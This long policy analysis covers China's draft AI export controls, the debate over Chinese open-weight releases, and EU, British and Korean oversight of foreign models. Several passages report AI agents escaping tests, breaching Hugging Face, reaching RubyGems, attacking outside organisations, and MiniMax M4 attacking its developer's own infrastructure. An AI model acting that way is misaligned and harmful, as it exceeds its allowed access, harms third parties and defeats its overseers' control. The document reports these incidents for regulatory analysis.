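The main entry on large models restricts any model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights), or has capability at a "globally leading level". A note in the annex defines that level as ranking in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute threshold is the same as in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, and on its own it would not cover strong Chinese models such as Kimi K2.5. Chinese developers have had to limit their use of computing power, and the other two tests can cover models trained with less of it.

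The size test already applies to several models. Rong lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro is below the threshold, with 1.6 trillion, but Rong says it ranks in the global top ten, without naming the ranking. It would therefore count as restricted if DeepSeek had not already published its weights.

Rong compares the threshold with each model's total number of parameters, but many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. In these mixture-of-experts models, much of the network consists of specialised parts, only a few of which are active for each token (a word or word fragment). According to China AI Dispatch's *the exit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. The total determines whether a model meets the size test, but the compute needed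 to train it depends largely on how many parameters are active.

Separate entries depend on training data instead of scale. The draft would ban exporting large models that are trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service, and would restrict exporting those trained on "important data". Both terms come from the Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a lower tier, which regions and government departments define in their own lists. A small, mediocre model could fall under the ban if its developer trained it on, say, sensitive power grid records.

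In Token Runner's translation, the annex only restricts the most capable models, and it uses "core" to describe data. The wording has already caused some confusion. An industry researcher told the state newspaper Global Times that the draft prohibits "core large models" and restricts "important large models" (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026), which sounds like a ban on the country's best systems.

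### Agents, hacking tools and hardware

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence, have their own entry. Rong gives the figures. The draft restricts an agent technology that passes any one of these tests:

- **Planning:** it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success on the subtasks.
- **Teamwork:** it can run at least 60 agents together, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and reaching 85% consistency.
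- **Tools:** it can use at least 200 third-party tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

An agent could meet the planning test and still usually fail at long tasks. If it succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time, with independent failures and no retries, it completes a chain of 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The percentages also mean little without a standard set of tasks, since the same agent might complete 95% of routine office tasks and 60% of difficult programming tasks. Rong expects the rules to affect productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu when those companies transfer the technology abroad or install it there.

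A second set of conditions covers fast decision-making in changing situations. A system meets it only if it responds within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, beats 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks, and either plans 20 steps ahead or runs ten agents at once. Rong sees this as a control on military technology that could also cover the engines behind game-playing AI for *StarCraft II* and *Honor of Kings*. The draft would ban all exports of high-performing agents built specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work.

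The draft would ban the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, but only restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI, so some foreign collaboration on security research would need a licence. This distinction makes sense for specialised tools but is hard to apply to a frontier model, which can do both. Officials would have to ban the export of a model that can write working exploits if they treated it as malicious-code technology, but its developer could get an automatic licence to publish the weights if they treated it as a general-purpose model. The spokesperson's answers do not make clear which entry takes priority.

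The hardware entries cover know-how but not finished products. Exporting technology for designing chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for connecting and managing clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, would require a licence. Rong says Huawei could still sell its chips abroad but could not freely transfer the designs. A Chinese company building a data centre with a cluster of that size in the Middle East or Southeast Asia would need permission to hand over the complete system or the source code that manages it.

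### What needs a licence

The Xinhua reporters Xie (谢) and Huang (黄) (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that how China's export rules treat a restricted model depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The Ministry of Commerce spokesperson applied this test to the main ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
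|---|---|
| Sells access by API, app, website or online software | No export licence |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence |
| Shares weights or methods that are already public | No export licence |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs it in the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
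| Sells or licenses unpublished technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

Officials grant an automatic licence almost as soon as someone applies for it. Besides the cases in the table, the spokesperson offered it for joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and having chips made abroad, which requires a Chinese designer to send its design to the foreign factory. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, would get still easier terms for some kinds of cooperation.

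The exemption for APIs is the clearest difference from American practice. The US Commerce Department treated remote use of Fable 5 by a foreigner as an export, a position the Chinese ministry rejects in writing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes the draft as covering deployment abroad but excluding API access. Combined with the domestic rules, the exemption leaves a gap, because a Chinese model that foreigners use only through an API needs neither a domestic filing nor an export licence, even if it is the most capable model in the country.

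The exemption's scope is unclear. The spokesperson granted it to models in the restricted category but did not mention models trained on core data, whose export the draft would ban. Exempting lightweight versions is also hard to reconcile with a test of whether technology crosses the border, because a model running on a phone in Jakarta has crossed it. The ministry presumably considers such versions too weak to matter, but the spokesperson did not say how small they must be.

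### One model, three ways abroad

Suppose a Chinese developer has trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.5 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, on 30 trillion tokens of text. None of it is core or important data. The developer first has to estimate the training compute, and the usual rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The six comes from the arithmetic of training. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts the next token. Working out how to adjust the parameters after the prediction takes about twice as much work again, or four more operations. For this model,

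6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is 9% of the threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 556 billion active parameters to reach 10^26. The formula leaves out later training stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. But those stages would have to use ten times as much compute as the original training to bring the total up to the threshold. The model also has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, so it is below both fixed thresholds.

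Now suppose that it ranks sixth in the world on the main public evaluations. That alone makes it a restricted model under the draft.

The simplest way for a Chinese developer to sell a model abroad is through an API running on servers in China. A customer in Brazil, for example, sends requests and gets text back, and the developer needs no export licence. If customers complain about delays or don't want to send their data to China, the developer may want to run the service from Singapore. That requires copying the weights there, which is an export. If the developer uses its own cloud in Singapore, it can get an automatic licence. Many developers rent servers instead, and the spokesperson extended the easier treatment only to a company's own cloud and similar cases where the risk is relatively controllable. Whether rented servers qualify could matter a great deal to a company like Moonshot,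 which is not a cloud provider.

Alternatively, the developer could publish the weights. The exemption for public technology does not apply yet, because the model is not public. Token Runner stresses that new open releases are not exempt. The developer applies, receives an automatic licence and uploads the files. The weights are then in the public domain, and anyone may download, install or pass them on. The exemption would not cover anything the developer has not released, such as its training code or a better version of the model.

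The most difficult case is a bank in Dubai that wants the unpublished model in its own data centre. The developer needs an ordinary licence, with both rounds of review. It cannot negotiate seriously with the bank until the first round is over, and officials can refuse. By the time the developer has permission, it may well have a newer model, and it may have to apply again if the bank wants that one instead.

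The rules thus make it easier to give the model to everyone than to one known customer. If the aim is to prevent misuse, this is backwards, since the developer could keep some control over the bank's copy but none over published weights. The rules make more sense as a way to keep control over valuable unpublished technology while supporting open-source development, which the spokesperson named as a goal. The developer can also avoid the ordinary licence by publishing the weights and then installing them for the bank, but competitors can then offer the bank the same model. The ordinary licence therefore mainly restricts models that their developers intend to keep closed, such as ERNIE 5.0.

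Before the final catalogue takes effect, the same developer would register the open release, as MiniMax did. It would also register the deal with the bank, because that deal involves licensing its technology for use abroad. It would not have to wait for approval of either.

### When rivals release better models

The ranking test applies at the time of export, so a model can become restricted or unrestricted without changing. If competitors release five better models, the developer's model falls from sixth place to eleventh. It is still below the compute and size thresholds, so the developer could then install it for the bank without a licence.

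China's controls can depend on decisions made in the United States, because the competitors that affect a Chinese model's ranking may be American. Faster American releases push Chinese models down the rankings and free them for export. If the US government instead keeps a leading model off the market and it disappears from public evaluations, every Chinese model below it moves up a place, and one that was eleventh becomes restricted.

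A top-ten ranking has an advantage over a fixed threshold because it updates automatically as better models appear. Developers learn to train equally good models with less compute, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP gradually catches fewer of the models it was meant for. The size threshold would keep restricting a model with 2 trillion parameters long after better ones had replaced it. The ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but it has to revise the list to do so. However, the ranking does not measure danger. Next year's eleventh-best model may be far better at hacking than this year's best, and the ranking test would leave it unrestricted.

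The criterion is also hard to apply. A developer usually needs to know whether it must apply for a licence before the model is released, when no outsider has ranked it. The developer would have to run public benchmarks itself and compare its scores with published ones. The choice of benchmark can then decide the result, because strong models score close together on an easy benchmark, and a difference of one point could move a model several places.

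Developers could exploit the rule's vague wording to keep a model out of the top ten. Some rankings list the same model several times at different settings, and a company could count each entry separately. It could also wait a few weeks for a rival's launch or choose the evaluation on which its model did worst, although a company trying to attract customers would want to advertise its best results. The ministries could prevent much of this by naming the evaluations in the final catalogue, fixing a date for the ranking and saying how to count different versions of a model. If they keep the phrase "mainstream public evaluations", officials will be able to decide case by case which models are in the top ten.

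## Whether China will close off its best models

Under the October draft, a Chinese developer could publish a new model's weights with an automatic licence. A few months earlier, the Ministry of Commerce had been discussing much stricter limits with the country's leading developers.

### The ministry's talks with developers

Reuters reported on July 7, 2026 that officials had spent the past month meeting technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The ministry led the meetings, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. The report, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people. Two said the talks covered both closed and open models, and two said the limits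 might apply only to future ones. Only one said officials had raised two further ideas, making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Reuters could not learn how any limits on foreign access would work.

Two weeks later, the Financial Times gave more detail, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarised. Officials were reportedly considering stopping foreigners from downloading the weights of the best models while still letting them use those models online. They were also considering limits on sending training data abroad, closer review of foreign takeovers, and a ban on foreign factories making advanced chips designed by companies such as Huawei. Companies reportedly warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make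 it harder to compete abroad.

The October draft is milder than the reported plan on the points that matter most to developers. It keeps foreigners' online access but replaces the download ban with an automatic licence, and it offers the same licence for having chips made abroad. The ministry may have accepted the companies' warnings, or the reported plan may only have been an opening position.

Legal scholars had meanwhile proposed sorting models into tiers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes three tiers that Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested in May at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. In the lowest tier, developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. In the middle tier, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.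 In the top tier, developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within a tightly controlled group. Reuters, working from a published summary of the roundtable, describes the top tier as barred from public release or restricted to domestic use.

The proposal has no official status, but Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on it, partly because Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the same logic to the public by late July. The October draft only partly supports their view. It has lighter and heavier procedures, but no entry bans a general-purpose model simply for being too capable.

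### Reasons to close

Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos because it could find weaknesses in Chinese software and Washington might use it against China. That worry is a reason to build a similar model, as Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has urged. Once a Chinese developer succeeds, it also becomes a reason to keep the model's weights secret, because publishing them would give the same ability to anyone who wants to attack China. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar working on a state-funded project, wants the government to bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

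Webster thinks a cyber threat could eventually lead Beijing to restrict open releases, but doubts that a more capable model would be enough by itself. Such a model would help a hostile group only if the group already had the skills, hardware and motive to attack China and better AI was all it lacked. A demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen could also persuade officials to restrict releases. He considers fear of dissidents a less likely trigger, since the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese citizens already verify and monitor their users. Officials may also feel they can wait, because if frontier models turn out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, American developers will probably find out first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release.

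A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason not to worry. Few groups or countries have the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and the only country that does, the United States, has stronger models of its own. But a criminal group can do a lot of damage with modest rented hardware. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

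Officials also want to keep valuable technology out of foreign hands, as they showed when they made Meta unwind its purchase of Manus, which had already moved to Singapore. According to Reuters, the authorities also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that regulations of July 1 gave the government broad powers to undo completed deals and block unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology. The regulations also encourage people to report attempts to evade export controls, such as routing technology through a third country.

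The Manus case is a clear warning to founders who hope to escape Beijing's control by moving abroad. It is weaker evidence about whether China will restrict open-weight models. Meta would have acquired a team and everything it went on to build, while someone who downloads a set of weights gets one finished model, which its developer will probably replace within months. A government could therefore block the sale of a company and still let that company give away its current model, without being inconsistent.

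The last reason to close is bargaining power. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that start-ups and research institutions around the world have come to depend on cheap Chinese models, and that Beijing is not cutting them off but is making clear that it can. The threat is limited because users keep the weights they have already downloaded, so Beijing can only withhold future models. Doing that even once would also give every foreign customer a reason to look elsewhere.

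### Reasons to stay open

China's shortage of advanced chips makes open release more attractive. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% of the computing power of the United States. A developer with few chips struggles to serve customers around the world while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies run the model on their own hardware, and outside developers find improvements. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to the model directly, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

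Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. They also argue that openness serves national security, because Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run a model offline only if they have its weights. But a rule that allowed the weights to be shared only within China would meet that need just as well.

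Openness can also bring in revenue. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after the success of DeepSeek's R1. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that a company can become famous by publishing a model and then earn money from its API and other partnerships. He added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API alone. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached $300 million after the launch of Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic. Moonshot and Alibaba have also sought a share of what outside companies earn by hosting their models, which would let them earn money more directly from publishing weights.

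Open models also give China influence, especially in poorer countries. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China promises to help developing countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the approach with Huawei's expansion in telecommunications. Chinese companies give the weights away, sell products and services around them, and benefit from the dependence that follows. Closing the best models would weaken this influence, though perhaps not by much, since many users in these countries could manage with a model one generation old.

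### What Xi Jinping endorsed

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes him telling his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Some newspapers and commentators took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its models.

Xi's promise was vague. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that he used a four-character slogan, "open source and openness", which first appeared in a national AI plan of 2017, years before ChatGPT. State media have applied it to data sets, cloud computing and chip architecture as well as models. A statement from the chair of a meeting at the same conference called for an open-source ecosystem, but also for governments to respect companies' own choices on matters such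 as intellectual property.

Webster points to the rest of Xi's speech. Of Xi's four points about international AI development, the first was openness and the second was security and "controllability". Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Since 2014 he has said that development and security each require the other, and China's rules on generative AI repeat the idea. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both open models and control over them, and has not decided how to balance the two.

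The October draft, published two months after his article, fits this reading well. It would let developers publish their models but require them to apply first, so officials could formally refuse. The reading does little, however, to predict whether any particular model will be opened or closed, because a government that wants both could do either. Individual releases are better evidence of where the balance lies.

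### The first registrations and releases

The first test of the October rules came within a week. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Reuters report *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes this as state approval. "Approval" seems too strong, because a registration is not a licence and foreigners were already using both companies' models. The registrations do show that the ministry wanted to reassure people quickly. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account wrote in the same post that AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans as usual.

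Both companies became more cautious in December. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy on what it calls systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company restated its commitment to open weights but will now approve hosted services and weight releases separately, so it may approve a model for only one of them. Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the safeguards of its hosted service, since the released weights do not include them. It assigns each model a level in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

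| Level | The model's capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The usual safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and evidence of an adequate safety margin |

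These levels depend on what other developers have released. If Moonshot published a model with better hacking ability, a DeepSeek model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming safer. The reasoning is that a model adds little danger if attackers can already download a better one. But if every developer followed the same rule, each release would make the next one easier, and only the leading company would face a hard decision. DeepSeek is often in the lead, so its best models will probably need committee approval. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management and staff, and invites outside experts when it sees a need.

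MiniMax went further with M4, which it launched in early December. *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (TechNode, 2026) gives its size as 2.74 trillion parameters, enough to make it a restricted model under the October draft. MiniMax places it at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. During testing, M4 broke published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken before, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax therefore restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

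Ma, who writes for the state newspaper Global Times, also reports that MiniMax and DeepSeek are delaying the release of their frontier models' weights. The article gives no dates and, for DeepSeek, describes only the new policy. It quotes an academic who says that the companies are raising the bar for frontier models and have not abandoned open source. Ma presents the restrictions as the companies' own initiative. That may well be true, but companies that met with the Ministry of Commerce in the summer, or heard about the meetings, had good reason to act before they were ordered to.

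Other delays stem from American actions, not Chinese policy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) says Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November. It may not appear until 2027, and the interval between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to new US limits on renting chips abroad and to American developers' efforts to stop others from training on their models' answers.

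### Closing for commercial reasons

A company may also keep a model closed because it expects to earn more that way. ByteDance has done this with its main Doubao models. Alibaba has gone back and forth. It sold Qwen 3 Max and the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and kept Qwen 3.7 closed. On July 19, two days after Xi's speech, it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. Webster thinks the Qwen 3.6 decision was probably commercial, because Alibaba is a large cloud provider that can serve many users itself and wants them to buy its other services.

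The timing of the Qwen 3.8 announcement suggests that political pressure can also favour openness, though it may not always outweigh the cost of training. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. Moonshot staff described a similar split between researchers and marketers, according to The Strategist's article.

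Who can still get a model often indicates whether it was closed for commercial or political reasons. A company that closes a model to make money will normally sell API access to foreigners, and will withhold the weights from most Chinese customers as well as foreign ones. If Chinese organisations can get the weights and comparable foreign ones cannot, the reason is more likely to be security policy, either the company's or the government's.

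### Three possible outcomes

**Routine registration.** Chinese developers might continue to publish their best models after completing some paperwork, with an automatic licence replacing registration once the catalogue is final. The registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax support this, but the releases Beijing had already allowed are better evidence. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, days after the reports that officials might block such downloads. By September Z.ai had released an open-weight model that, by an American developer's account, matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. If officials had a fixed limit on hacking ability, that model would probably have reached it. This outcome would be visible if the final catalogue kept the automatic licence and a developer then released the full weights of a restricted model no more than a few weeks after launching it as a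 service.

**Delayed open release.** A developer might instead offer a top model as a service for months before publishing its weights, and use that time to test it and fix weaknesses. DeepSeek's separate approvals make this possible, and Ma's report suggests that it has begun. The best measure is the time between a model's launch as a service and the release of its weights, which was 11 days for Kimi K3. A gap of three months or more at several companies would show a real change. GLM-5.5 does not count, because Z.ai has not launched it in any form. A delay might end when a competitor publishes a better model, since that makes approval easier under DeepSeek's rules.

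Beijing might keep the strongest models inside China, either by blocking foreign downloads, as the Financial Times described, or by cutting off online access as well. The July talks and Chen's top tier show that officials and scholars have considered it. MiniMax's decision to reserve some of M4's capabilities for Chinese institutions is the first known case of something similar, though it doesn't cover the whole model. The draft rules suggest a different approach, since they exempt API access. The clearest sign of a change would be a final catalogue without the automatic licence for new weights. Another would be a ministry refusing to license an open release while Chinese organisations continued to receive the weights.

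On this evidence, the few strongest models will most likely be released after a delay over the next year, while nearly all the rest will go through routine registration. Developers will probably hold back particular hacking or biological capabilities more often, as MiniMax did. A complete domestic-only rule seems unlikely unless something like a serious attack on Chinese systems using a Chinese open-weight model changes officials' view of the risk.

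## Europe and other countries that rely on foreign models

The United States and China can restrict frontier models at the source because the developers are on their territory. Almost every other government has to deal with models that foreign companies build, and its firmest control is over entry to its own market. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for market entry. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them against developers of general-purpose models.

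### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The Act applies once a developer makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts API access, downloads, cloud services and integration into an app as making a model available. An American or Chinese company therefore has to comply even if it serves European customers entirely from servers in its own country. China's draft export rules exempt this kind of remote use, and lawyers disagree about whether US export law covers it.

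The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this category. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is weaker than expected for its training compute, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

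The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute than the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It will probably need this power for strong Chinese models that, like Kimi K2.5, appear to fall below the threshold. China's ranking test would cover a top-ten model without an official having to designate it.

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
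|---|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

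The open-source exemption applies only if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute it. The developer also must not monetise the model. Moonshot's custom licence for Kimi K3 may not qualify, and the share of hosting revenue that Moonshot and Alibaba have sought is hard to reconcile with the ban on monetisation. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whatever their licence.

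Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts small firms that adapt models for their own products, and it also exempts someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and republishes it, though other laws may still apply.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

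The AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, can evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. CAISI depends on developers' cooperation for comparable access to closed American models.

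If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding.

Developers can be fined for ignoring such requests or for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the maximum for the largest developers.

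These powers work best on closed models, since a recall cannot remove weights that Europeans have already downloaded. Using them against a leading American model would also be politically awkward. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, European customers would lose the same model that Washington took from them in June.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major case concerns agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient,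 according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by December 6. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

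Anyone bringing a formal case would first have to show that the Act applies. Article 2, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Recital 25, which explains the purpose of the exclusion, extends it to research aimed at a commercial product. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the plainest reading is that the developers' duties had not yet begun. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on sale.

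*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the European Commission as saying that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. The notification rule supports this view, since a developer may have to report a model that it is still training. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

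The Act also says that the research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as something a developer does on purpose to gather data on how a system performs. These escapes were accidents, so they do not seem to fit that definition, even when an agent hacked a real company.

The Commission's case would be much easier if a company was already selling the model in Europe when it escaped. The guidelines also count a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service it sells. Failure to report an incident may be simpler to prove than poor risk assessment. Soares notes that, according to Brussels, OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package repository. Even that charge seems to assume that the Act covers an escape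 during testing.

Even if the Commission won the argument, it would not have a very effective remedy, because it would struggle to recall a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and switched to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify preventive measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem.

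### Voluntary testing in Britain and a new law in South Korea

The British government's AISI tests models that companies voluntarily share with it. This arrangement has given it early access to several frontier models without a law like the EU's. In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers to stop sharing new models with AISI before release. It argued that the United States should be the first to check American companies' systems, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

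The administration soon dropped the request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on October 12. During the dispute, Britain had no legal claim to the models. A law like Article 92 would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse the request, but it could also have put the company under two conflicting obligations. If the US government had issued an export control order instead of a request, Anthropic would probably have obeyed it, because criminal prosecution is a greater threat than a European-style fine.

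South Korea's AI Basic Act, which carries light penalties, took effect in January 2026, after the science ministry missed its own deadline for drafting the detailed rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The strictest safety duties apply only to systems that reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and meet further conditions. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country.

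The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Complying would cost a frontier developer far more than that. The fine is too small to give foreign companies much reason either to leave the Korean market or to obey the law. Neither the Korean law nor the British arrangement helped when the US government cut off access to models that both countries wanted.

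### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with roughly 50 partners. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* says that the founders were American companies and organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and that no European institution had access to Mythos at that point. In mid-April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to give British banks access within days. In May, Japan's three largest banks were about to become the first Japanese companies with access, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*.

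The largest expansion came on June 2, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries, without naming them. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Shin's *US export controls on Mythos* (2026) reports that South Korean government agencies and companies had also just joined when the June suspension began. The EU got access about two months after the first American organisations, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

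The wait mattered because the early partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in their first weeks. Europeans benefited whenever an American company fixed a product they also used. But nobody could use the model to check software that only a European utility or ministry runs until the software's owner, or the company that maintains it, joined.

### How allies responded to the June suspension

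The June 12 order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. When South Korea's science ministry met on June 15, it was still working out what the order covered, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*.

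The G7 leaders were meeting in France that week. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". At the opening dinner, some of their representatives spoke to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use the restricted models for cyber defence, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was also in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. He hoped for progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos*.

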